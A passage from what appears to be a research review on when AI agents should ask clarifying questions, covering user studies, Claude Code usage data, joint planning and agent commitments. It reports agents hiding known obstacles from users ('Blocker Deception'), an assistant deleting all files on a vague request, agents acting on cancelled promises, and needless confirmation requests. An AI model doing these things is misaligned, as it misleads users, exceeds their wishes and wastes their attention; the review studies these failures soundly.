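The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people in 456 sessions. Compared with the untrained model, it helped people produce images closer to a reference picture, with fewer questions and in less time. This is stronger evidence than the simulated tests of Clariti and CLEAT because real people answered the questions. But images are an easier test, because the user can see at once whether the car is red, while the manager can't as easily tell that the sales report covers the wrong quarter.

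These methods mostly train agents to question every user in the same way. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead train agents to adapt their questions to the individual, rewarding them for completing the task and for limiting the burden on the user. Such an agent could learn to stop asking a manager whether "quarter" means fiscal or calendar quarter if the manager always wants fiscal. Clariti's training relies on what a typical user is likely to know, which is more practical when an agent has no history with the user.

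## When do clarifying questions annoy or burden people?

Studies with people mostly contradict the belief that users dislike questions. People tend to welcome a few relevant questions that they can answer quickly. They object more to questions that are irrelevant, produce nothing useful or interrupt other work. These studies are a better guide to the burden on users than experiments that penalize an agent for each question, because researchers choose the size of the penalty themselves and simulated users can't show whether it is realistic.

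### Good and poor questions in web search

Researchers first tested these reactions on search engines. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people do search tasks, such as gathering information about Bellevue, Washington. The participants typed queries, bookmarked useful pages and rated the experience afterward. Some saw only ordinary search results, while others also saw a panel at the top of the page with a question and up to five answers to click.

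The researchers wrote the questions in advance and graded their quality. In the Bellevue task, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" A mediocre one asked whether the user wanted Bellevue in Nebraska, and a poor one asked what the user wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1–5) | Positive about helpfulness | Correct pages found | Session length | Correct pages per minute |
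|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 1.9 | 67 s | 1.7 |
| Only poor | 3.00 | 22% | 2.2 | 69 s | 1.9 |
| Only middling | 3.63 | 50% | 1.6 | 56 s | 1.7 |
| Only good | 3.65 | 72% | 3.0 | 90 s | 2.0 |

People who saw only good questions were the most satisfied and found the most correct pages, but they also spent the most time. People who saw only poor questions were the least satisfied, yet they found slightly more correct pages per minute than people who saw no questions. Poor questions may therefore have annoyed people without slowing them down. The evidence is weak because no group differed significantly in pages or time from the group that saw no questions, and the paper reports no significance tests for satisfaction.

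Showing a question after every search, whatever its quality, worked less well. Under this policy, even in sessions that included good questions, users found only 1.4 correct pages per minute, and satisfaction was 3.32. Zou and colleagues conclude that a search engine should show a question only when it is likely to be good.

After one poor question, people still clicked on an answer to a good question later in the session 61% of the time, compared with 12% when the later question was also poor. But average satisfaction was lower in sessions where a good question followed a poor one (3.04) than in those where both questions were good (3.33).

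*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found that good questions improved both performance and satisfaction. But it found that both middling and poor questions did harm, and that users might do better with no questions at all. The two studies differ on how good a question has to be. Whether people engaged with a question also depended on the quality of the search results and on how hard the task seemed.

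Programmers seem to prefer questions that target the missing detail. In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) showed undergraduate research assistants 100 vague programming requests, each with questions from two models. The students rated the questions from the model trained to ask clarifying questions as more precise in 68% of cases. But they were judging someone else's conversation, so their ratings may not reflect how people react to questions that interrupt their own work.

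Research on search engines may understate how much a poor question from an agent would annoy people. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that a search user can skip the question and go straight to the results. When an agent pauses until the user replies, the user has no results to skip to.

An agent can soften this by giving a provisional answer along with the question. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested this with 12 people using a health assistant. They disagreed about whether the questions belonged below or beside the answer, but they all preferred to see the full answer immediately, without having to click to expand it. The sales agent could show the manager a fiscal report and ask about calendar months before sending it to anyone else.

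### How many questions people will answer

People will answer quite a few questions if each takes little effort and visibly helps. For *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) had 53 crowd workers read a product description and then find that product in an online store's catalog. The system asked whether particular words were relevant to the product. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", or stop whenever they liked. After each answer, they saw pictures of the 16 most likely products.

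Participants answered an average of 11.4 questions per product, with a median of 7, and took about 7 seconds for each. In a questionnaire afterward, about half said they would be willing to answer 6 to 10.

For this group, the system corrected any wrong answers before using them. A second group of 48 people used a version that did not correct their answers, so a mistake could push the right product down the list. They answered an average of 21 questions per product and were less happy with the system.

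| | Wrong answers corrected | Answers taken as given |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

The second group may have tired because they answered more questions, because the questions didn't help them, or both. The study can't separate the two causes, but it does show that people judge questions both by the effort they take and by whether answering gets them closer to what they want.

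An agent's user would probably tolerate fewer questions than these workers did. The workers were paid, had nothing else to do and could answer with one click. A question about how a sales report should treat returned goods takes more thought.

In the study's first group, 98% said the questions were easy, but 17% of the group's answers contradicted the product description participants had just read, and another 10% were "not sure". The "not sure" answers took an average of 10.8 seconds, compared with 6.6 for correct answers, so questions that people can't answer take more of their time and give the system little information. People answered a few questions wrong almost every time, which suggests that those questions were poorly worded.

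If real users make even half as many mistakes, experiments with simulated users overstate how much clarifying questions help. An agent can give users a chance to catch a mistake by stating its interpretation, for example "I'll cover May to July".

### The moment of asking

Answering a question takes time, and the user may also have to find their place in other work afterward, a problem long studied in research on interruptions. Adamczyk and Bailey's *If Not Now, When?* (2004) found that the moment of an interruption affects how people feel about it. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), which describes a coding assistant that offers unrequested help, draws two principles from this research: interruptions disturb people least when their mental workload is low, and when they are starting a task or moving between parts of it.

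Software can't easily tell when someone's workload is low. The assistant in that paper treated 30 seconds without typing or cursor movement as a sign of low workload, but a programmer who pauses may be thinking hard. Software can more easily detect the end of a piece of work, such as when the programmer runs the program.

Recovering from an interruption can take much longer than answering the question. According to the review of earlier research in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026), programmers need 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. These figures aren't specific to clarifying questions, but they suggest that a question someone can answer in 7 seconds might disrupt their work for a quarter of an hour. Completion times alone can also miss the burden. *The Cost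 of Interrupted Work: More Speed and Stress* (Mark et al., 2008) found that people worked faster when interrupted, but under more stress.

The best field evidence on timing comes from Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*. They added unrequested offers of help to a programming editor, which professional developers used for five days on their own projects. Each offer appeared as a small notice that the developer could open, dismiss or ignore. They logged 229 offers on 18 machines, and 15 developers completed a survey at the end.

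| When the offer appeared | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer saved a finished set of changes (a commit) | 155 | 52% | not given |
| After the developer made an ambiguous request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Offers after a rejected edit did worst, and one developer compared them to advertising. Kuo and colleagues' explanation is that a developer who has just finished a set of changes is ready to review them, while one who has just rejected an edit probably already knows what they want to do next.

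The middle row is the most relevant to clarifying questions. Developers opened these offers almost as often as those that followed a commit, perhaps because they had just made a request and were still thinking about it. The offers mixed guidance on the request with suggestions for better code, so this isn't a direct test of clarifying questions. The rates for all three kinds of offer stayed stable over the five days, but the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8. The developers who minded the notices most may have stopped using the editor.

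Frequency matters as well as timing. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites a study of 65 people by Chen and colleagues (2025). In that study, 90% preferred a programming assistant that took the user's current state into account, compared with 47% for a more persistent version.

Another reason for an agent to ask early is that the user is most likely to be paying attention just after making the request. An agent that first asks halfway through a long task will often reach someone who has moved on to other work. If it finds a gap in the instructions that late and has other parts of the task to do, it could hold the question until the user next checks in.

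A user may also resent a question that the agent could have answered by looking in the user's files. The closest evidence is a comment in Kuo and colleagues' study from a developer who was surprised that the word "simplify" didn't give the assistant enough information. None of these experiments compared questions about facts in the user's files with questions about facts that only the user knew. A manager would probably mind the question about quarters more if last quarter's report was in the same folder.

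### Users who feel understood check less

People can be satisfied with an assistant that asks questions even when the questions make the result worse. In *CLARA* (2026), six people tried different systems for planning how to tidy a desk, organize a floor and arrange a kitchen. They rated the system that asked no questions lower, both on matching what they had in mind and on satisfaction. With so few people, and systems that may have differed in other ways, the study provides little evidence about why the ratings differed.

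*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger experiment that measured what people did as well as how they felt. In it, 180 people each worked through three everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. The assistant asked half of the participants two multiple-choice questions about their preferences before making a recommendation, and gave the other half a recommendation without asking any questions.

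Every decision came with three firm requirements, and two of the three recommendations each person received broke one of them. In one scenario, a smart lock had to be working within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install the lock or have someone else do it. If the user chose to install it, the faulty recommendation matched that choice but included a part that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could accept the recommendation unchanged or say what they wanted changed.

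| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt that it understood their needs (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations where they named the fault | 38% | 30% |

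All of these differences are statistically significant except the last. Of the people who answered questions, only 17% agreed that doing so took extra effort, and 91% found the questions relevant. They rated each question's usefulness at about 8 out of 10. They didn't dislike being asked, but they checked the result less and accepted more mistakes.

Part of the extra acceptance was reasonable. When the assistant asked no questions, it chose at random between the user's possible preferences, so some people had good reason to request changes. People who weren't asked questions requested a different option because of taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% for people who had answered questions.

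More troubling, people who answered questions accepted 60% of the recommendations whose fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, but only 43% of those whose fault concerned something else. They also named the fault less often when the assistant had asked about its topic (23% of cases, compared with 37%). The exchange may have made the topic feel settled, or people may have looked less closely at a passage that matched the preference they had just expressed. Zheng and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because the assistant always used the answers it received.

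A manager who has just chosen "fiscal" might be less likely to notice that the July figures are incomplete. Zheng's team suggests that the assistant check its work most carefully on the topics it asked about. It could also tell the user which requirements it has verified.

In a study by Kuo and colleagues, developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to suggested code in chats the assistant had prompted, compared with 101 seconds in chats they had started themselves. The researchers interpret the shorter time as greater efficiency, but it could also mean the developers read less carefully. The study didn't measure whether they accepted more bad code. In the survey, 66% said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% rated the suggestions as reliable.

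Multiple-choice questions seem to keep the effort of answering low. Participants in Zheng's study chose between two options, each with a benefit and a drawback, such as a larger apartment with a longer ride home. But no group answered the same questions in their own words, so the study doesn't show that people prefer multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues in which clarifying questions raised users' trust and confidence but required more mental effort.

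### How much people want agents to ask

Even a relevant, well-timed question won't suit everyone. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) argue that the decision to ask should depend on how ambiguous the request is and how much the particular user values speed and ease compared with care. They tested methods for language models, not people's reactions, but the point also follows from the value of information. If a manager is rushing to a meeting, the answer about quarters may not be worth the interruption, and in that case the agent should guess.

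Programmers differ in what they want from agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a check before changes to critical or security-sensitive code. The other 43% and 35%, respectively, did not choose these options.

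Bad experiences may explain some of the difference. Among developers who said they stepped in because agents misunderstood the task, 66% wanted a pause for ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. One developer complained of spending "more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions". A developer like this may find an agent's guesses more tiring than its questions.

The developers also rated how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2%. A setting for each user would therefore fit better than a setting for each activity, but it would still miss much of the variation, since neither factor explained the remaining 70%. Developers who let an agent work independently may also still want it to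 ask questions.

More requests don't necessarily lead to more careful decisions. In the same survey, 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking at it closely. Developers who gave their agents more independence tended to do this more often. These were permission requests, not questions about the task, but users might dismiss routine clarifying questions in the same way by choosing the first option. The survey also relies on what developers remember and are willing to admit.

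Kuo and colleagues found conflicting preferences in their much smaller group. One developer wanted the assistant to review every commit automatically, while another said that "dismissing the dialog is annoying". The second developer also wanted the assistant to move a failed request into the chat without asking first.

An agent that has never worked with someone can't know whether they mind clarifying questions, but the user can say so in the request. Models can take this into account, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Pu and colleagues' test with a busy executive.

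## How often do agents in everyday use stop to ask?

In experiments that deliberately left out information the agent needed, models ranged from never asking to asking in 81% of attempts. Measuring how often agents ask questions when people use them for their own work requires usage records. Some of the most detailed public ones come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by the complexity of the user's goal. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

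On the most complex tasks, Claude also stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary of the study on the community site of CFA UK, a society for investment professionals. This result is easy to confuse with the comparison between simple and complex tasks, and neither gives the actual rate of questions. Both would hold if Claude asked in 5% of simple sessions and 11% of complex ones, and users interrupted 5% of the complex ones, but also if all three figures were four times as high.

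Anthropic takes the first comparison as a sign that Claude's questions partly track its uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Questions are especially common in plan mode, so if people turn it on mainly for difficult work, questions would increase with complexity even if Claude's judgment about when to ask stayed the same. Complex tasks also leave more to ask about. If a complex task has five times as many gaps as a simple one, an agent that asks twice as many questions leaves a larger share of the gaps unmentioned.

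Claude also classified the sessions. The researchers couldn't read the conversations for privacy reasons, but they checked the classifications against internal data where possible. The sessions come from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software, so the results may not apply to agents that do other work, such as writing sales reports.

Most questions probably reach users who are still paying attention. The median turn, the time between a user's message and Claude's next stop, lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Users are much more likely to have left by the time Claude asks a question at the end of a turn that long.

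### Why Claude stops and why users interrupt

The researchers used a separate sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions to find out why work stopped. Claude grouped the reasons, and the table lists the five most common for each type of stop.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
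| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the 13% is clearly about what the user meant. Some of the 35% probably belongs with it, because a choice between approaches can be a decision about the task. Whether the sales report should have a single sheet or one per region depends on what the manager wants, while the choice between two formulas that give the same total doesn't. Clarifying questions made up between 13% and 48% of Claude's stops, depending on how many of these choices count.

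Users most often interrupted Claude to supply context or corrections. Perhaps Claude should have asked first in some of these cases, but in others users will have been correcting plain mistakes that no question would have prevented.

### Questions that the logs can't judge

A log contains the questions an agent asked, but not the ones it should have asked. If an agent uses calendar quarters in a sales report without asking whether the user meant fiscal quarters, the session looks the same as one in which the instructions were complete.

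Usage data also can't show whether a question improved the work. That requires running the same task from the same point with and without the question, as CLEAT does in simulation. Comparing sessions with and without questions would be misleading because harder tasks produce more questions and probably more failures, so even useful questions could appear to do harm. A developer could get a fairer answer by turning off the question tool in a random share of low-risk sessions and comparing how often users had to correct the result with and without it.

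### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

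Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users who approve every command can object before it runs, so they rarely have to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Other explanations could account for part of the pattern. Experienced users may take on harder work, which needs more correction, and some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people eventually changing a setting. The approval figures also cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. A user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the study's release in February, and people who use a coding agent that heavily may have differed from other users from the start.

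In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action, blocks those it classifies as too risky, and automatically approves the rest. After a block, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with evidence that people had stopped reading permission requests. Users approved 97% of them. In a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, one request in each session showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.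 They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Even so, the decline within a session suggests that people become less attentive as they see more similar requests.

Auto mode replaces permission requests, but these figures don't measure its effect on clarifying questions. The February data on why Claude stops predates auto mode, so the mix of reasons may be different now.

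### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes the decisions in Claude Code, using about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude.

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This fits with the large share of stops in which Claude offered a choice of approaches. But the count doesn't separate decisions users stated in their first message from those they made because Claude asked, so it can't show how many planning decisions came from questions.

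A typical session had about four turns, with around 10 actions per user message. Claude took about 16 actions per message when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

Success also varied with users' knowledge of the task. The study counted a session as a verified success if the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. Expertise was judged partly by how precisely users framed their instructions, so the result is consistent with experiments in which complete instructions raised success. However, it is weak evidence of cause because models judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. Anthropic also couldn't observe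 what happened to the work afterward, so a session could have counted as a success if a manager thanked Claude for a report that covered the wrong quarter.

### How products build asking in

Products differ in who or what decides when to ask. Some research products ask the user intake questions before they start a long search, so the model doesn't have to notice that information is missing. This could help a lot with research agents, since those in Wen and colleagues' tests rarely asked anything. The drawback is that people who wrote a complete request may have to answer questions anyway.

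A plan mode also makes the agent stop, but it gives the user a whole proposal to check. People seem to take this check more seriously than permission requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of requests to carry out an action. Some users who rejected a plan may have caught a misunderstanding before Claude acted on it, while others may only have wanted a small revision or changed their mind. Experiments are needed to show whether writing a plan together improves the result.

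With a multiple-choice tool such as AskUserQuestion, the model decides when to ask. The format suits a choice between two or three approaches, which was Claude's most common reason for stopping. The tool depends on the model detecting the choice, and the run pauses until the user answers.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model GPT-6 Astra can send a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply, according to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. If the user doesn't respond, the model proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits when the decision is consequential. This closely resembles the policy Wang and colleagues had worked out in theory. If the manager never replied about the sales report, the agent could assume a color scheme but wait for an answer before emailing the board.

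The design leaves the model to judge which decisions are consequential. That may be the difficult part, since agents in Ji and colleagues' tests acted about as often when a mistake could spread widely as when it couldn't. Those tests used other models, though. The announcement describes how OpenAI wants Codex to behave but gives no measurement of how often it chooses correctly.

### What developers tell their models

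OpenAI publishes general rules for its models in the Model Spec. In the first version, the default was to ask clarifying questions "when necessary", according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that in a 2025 version, the instruction was to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. The newer wording explicitly allows an agent to go ahead without asking and tell the user what it has assumed.

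OpenAI's October 27 version (2025) applies the idea to agents. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this kind of mistake, the model should identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask as appropriate. Moving the files into a folder does little damage even if the assistant has misread the request, but deleting them is acceptable only if the user wanted them deleted.

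The September announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives a more specific standard, that the model should fill routine gaps from context and ask when the answer could change the outcome. This is close to the value-of-information rule but leaves out the burden on the user. An answer that would change the outcome only slightly may not be worth an interruption.

OpenAI also treats needless asking as a fault. Its safety report *GPT-5.4 Thinking* includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in a set of tests for deceptive behavior. One example would be an agent that asks "Shall I go ahead?" when it already has all the authority it needs.

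Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to train their models to do the same. It regards a model's ability to recognize its own uncertainty as a safety property that adds to outside protections such as permission systems. But it opposes rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that they slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live production systems, even with auto mode on.

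None of these rules sets a threshold for when to ask. A developer can't tell from "when appropriate" whether an agent that is 90% sure of the quarter should ask. The rules are also only instructions and training aims, and a model that can apply one in theory may not follow it in practice, as the DelegationBench results suggest.

### Obstacles that agents don't report

An agent that runs into an obstacle and doesn't ask about it can still mention it in the final report. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, the new models failed more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace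 tasks.

OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a page on this problem titled "Blocker Deception". According to the company's safety overview, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models were more likely to leave out known obstacles. This differs from failing to notice that "second quarter" has two meanings, because the agent has already come across the problem and the user could act on it if told.

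Suppose an agent preparing a sales report finds that the July ledger is missing. If it asks, the manager can send the file. If it estimates July's sales from the previous two months and notes this at the top of the report, the manager can treat the total with caution. If it doesn't mention the estimate, the manager gets a finished report that lists July's sales as $2 million when they were actually $3 million. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, so how often a user hears about an obstacle depends on the harness as well as the model.

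## What changes when user and agent write the goal or plan together?

A clarifying question settles one point, and the agent then decides what to do with the answer. When user and agent write a plan together, the agent proposes the steps, the user edits or rejects them, and both work from the result. For the sales report, the manager might add a comparison with last year to the agent's plan and decide to email the board personally.

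Joint planning gives the user more control than answering questions does, but more to read. It also changes who writes the goal, because the user often starts from the agent's wording.

### A plan that both sides can edit

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that puts an agent inside a document editor, where many scientists already keep their notes and to-do lists. The paper illustrates the system with a fictional researcher, Nora, who wants to know how AI agents could get feedback from people.

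1. Nora highlights the question in her notes and calls the agent. It uses the rest of the document as context and proposes several plans, and she picks one.
2. She edits the plan like any bulleted list. She deletes a summary step and changes another so that it looks for prominent authors. If an edit makes later steps pointless, the agent replaces them.
3. She assigns each step to the agent or to herself. The agent gets the paper searches, while she keeps the choice of starting papers and the work of connecting their ideas.
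4. She runs the plan all at once or one step at a time. When the agent reaches one of her steps, it pauses.
5. She checks each result in a sidebar, removing irrelevant papers and adding ones the agent missed. Later steps use her corrected list.
6. When a result gives her a new idea, she changes the remaining steps and runs them again.

The last step is the main difference from a plan that the user approves once. People often learn what they want by seeing a result. The junior researchers, for example, rewrote their questions after a disappointing report. Users can apply what they learn if the plan stays open to changes.

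In a lab study, 16 researchers in computer science and related fields did one task from their own projects with Cocoa and another with a chatbot. Both systems used the same GPT-4o agent and the same tools for finding papers. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer than the chatbot and no harder to use. Seven researchers then used Cocoa in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide the steps between themselves and the agent.

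These results reflect participants' opinions of the systems, not the quality of their research. The chatbot also had no editable plan, so the advantage could have come from the shared plan, the division of work or the editable results. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that testing a chatbot that had to show an editable plan before starting would help separate these causes.

People who tried the system described in *Magentic-UI* (2025) also valued joint planning, partly because plans are subjective and hard for an agent to predict. They were less enthusiastic about approving individual actions. Six thought the agent didn't need permission to add an item to a shopping cart, although two others preferred more approvals than strictly necessary.

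Joint planning also makes success harder to measure, because the user may change the task along the way. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI on three tasks at once. The researchers checked each result by hand and adjusted what counted as correct to fit the user's changes.

### Whether editing the plan improves the result

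*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the largest of these experiments on planning, used an old model, GPT-3.5-turbo. It had 248 people work with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, paying a credit card bill and setting an alarm. It compared four arrangements, in which the user could edit the plan, check each action as the agent carried it out, do both, or do neither.

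Users who were allowed to edit the plan could add, delete, reword or split steps. Splitting mattered because the system turned each main step into exactly one action. If one step covered both buying euros and selling dollars, the agent might make only one of the transactions. A user who noticed this could split the step.

Taking part helped users repair faulty plans and correct errors during the work. According to Feng and colleagues' summary of the experiment, taking part in the execution was what significantly raised performance. But it required a lot of mental effort and made users less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, users made the plan worse. Three of the six tasks began with a correct plan, which editing could not improve.

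He and colleagues also measured whether people trusted the right plans. They counted trust as accurate if a user trusted a plan that experts had given the top rating, or distrusted a plan with any lower rating. Editing plans did not make trust more accurate, and the researchers suggest that plausible but wrong plans misled people. A manager could be misled in the same way by the step "add up the second-quarter ledgers", which looks sensible but repeats the ambiguity of the original request.

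Current models write much better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo, so users now have fewer mistakes to fix. The remaining mistakes may be harder to spot in an otherwise good plan, which would make the finding about trust more relevant than the one about performance.

### What an agent owes after agreeing to a plan

An agreed plan often includes something the agent will do later. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026, a different team from Ask2Decide's) uses a formal six-part definition of such a commitment, taken from research on how software agents interact.

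| Part | In the sales example |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The agent |
| Creditor | The manager |
| Condition | The July ledger is final |
| Action | Email the report to the board |
| Time window | By 5 p.m. on Friday |
| Release | The manager cancels the email |

Once the condition holds, the debtor owes the creditor the action within the time window, unless the creditor releases the debtor. This definition states what the agent owes but doesn't address whether it has a motive to do it.

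Tang and colleagues call a commitment empty if nothing in the agent's setup can carry it out. The agent may lack the necessary tool, as when it promises to send an email without access to email. It may not be running at the right time, since many chatbots run only when the user writes. Or it may promise something on behalf of a person it can't contact, such as a call from a colleague. An agent with a reminder tool can also promise a reminder and never set it.

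To see how often this happens, the researchers gave 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The models had no tools and no information about what they could do after replying. Of their replies, 37.2% contained an empty promise and another 8.7% reported an action that never happened, for a total failure rate of 45.9%.

GPT-6.1 Sol judged the replies and was stricter than human annotators. If the annotators were right every time they disagreed with it, the failure rate would still be at least 31.5%. The rate also depends on the choice of requests. Across two versions of the assistant, models failed on 51.7% of the requests the researchers wrote from templates and 26.2% of those adapted from real voice-assistant commands.

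GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its replies, although it graded them itself. It usually declined or explained how users could set up what they wanted themselves. When it had a scheduling tool, it often asked for a missing detail, such as the reminder's time. Impossible promises therefore seem to be mostly a problem with smaller models.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the open models:

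- **Telling the model what it can do after its reply.** This reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when the model had no tools, but made no difference when it had a scheduler.
- **Ordering it never to promise an action it hasn't scheduled.** Failures fell by 40.6 percentage points without tools. With a scheduler, however, models more often declined reminders that they could have set.
- **Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones.** Failures fell by 42.5 points without tools, and this led to fewer needless refusals than the strict order did.

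A planning tool could run the same kind of check on every future step before asking the user to approve the plan. The manager can't easily tell that an agent proposing to email the board on Friday won't be running then.

### Who can cancel

Even when an agent can keep its promise, it may be unclear who can release the agent from it if several people give instructions. Suppose the agent has promised a sales manager a report, and a colleague from finance writes, "Don't bother sending that report." In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that the colleague needs standing, meaning the right to release that particular promise. The person who asked for the report has standing, and so does anyone that person or the operator's policy authorizes, but higher rank alone doesn't give it. The agent should therefore check with the sales manager, unless the manager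 has put the colleague in charge of the report.

Wei and colleagues tested six models in scripted workplace chats. In each chat, the agent had promised to do something once a condition was met, such as book a room when the agenda was final, and someone then tried to cancel the task. The agent could err by acting even though someone with the authority to cancel had done so, or by dropping the task because someone without that authority told it to.

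Smaller models tended to act even after a cancellation. Qwen3.5 9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the requester had cancelled it directly. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then lost track of it a few turns later. Two stronger models, Qwen3.8 27B and GPT-6.1 Sol, never made this mistake, but they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs after a colleague cancelled it directly. In some of these runs the models simply failed to act, since they also did nothing in 31% and 17% of runs in which nobody had cancelled.

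In another version, the requester cancelled and a colleague then told the agent to go ahead. Five of the six models obeyed the colleague in 67% to 100% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

A one-paragraph policy on who could cancel a promise raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy across all situations from 50% to 81%. It didn't stop the smaller models from acting on cancelled promises, because they had lost track of the cancellation. A ledger did help them. The agent used it to record each promise, its current status and who had changed that status, and Qwen3.5 9B then carried out cancelled promises in 6% of runs instead of 67%.

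When the agent had a ledger but no policy, it wrongly recorded a cancellation by someone who had no right to cancel in 42% to 85% of the relevant runs, depending on the model. Agents did best with both the policy and the ledger. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy was 49% with the policy alone and 83% with both.

A shared plan should record who asked for each step and whether the request still stands. Recording only the requester can make an agent more likely to carry out cancelled requests. Wei and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B a note of whom each open promise was for, but did not update it after cancellations. The model carried out cancelled promises in 74% of runs, compared with 53% without the note.

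The experiment tested cancelling a promise and reviving it, but not changing its terms. A colleague who asks for calendar quarters instead of fiscal ones raises a similar problem, but an agent might handle it differently because the change looks smaller. Whether an agent follows a plan that nobody has tried to change is a separate question.

### How much of the goal comes from the AI

Even a user who approves every step may have written little of the plan. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a method called CoTrace to measure each side's share. It divides a goal into an outcome, such as a day's itinerary for New York, and requirements that someone can check, such as a rest stop after lunch. A language model then traces each requirement to the messages that led to it and scores their influence. One side's contribution to a requirement r is the sum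 of the influence scores of its actions a:

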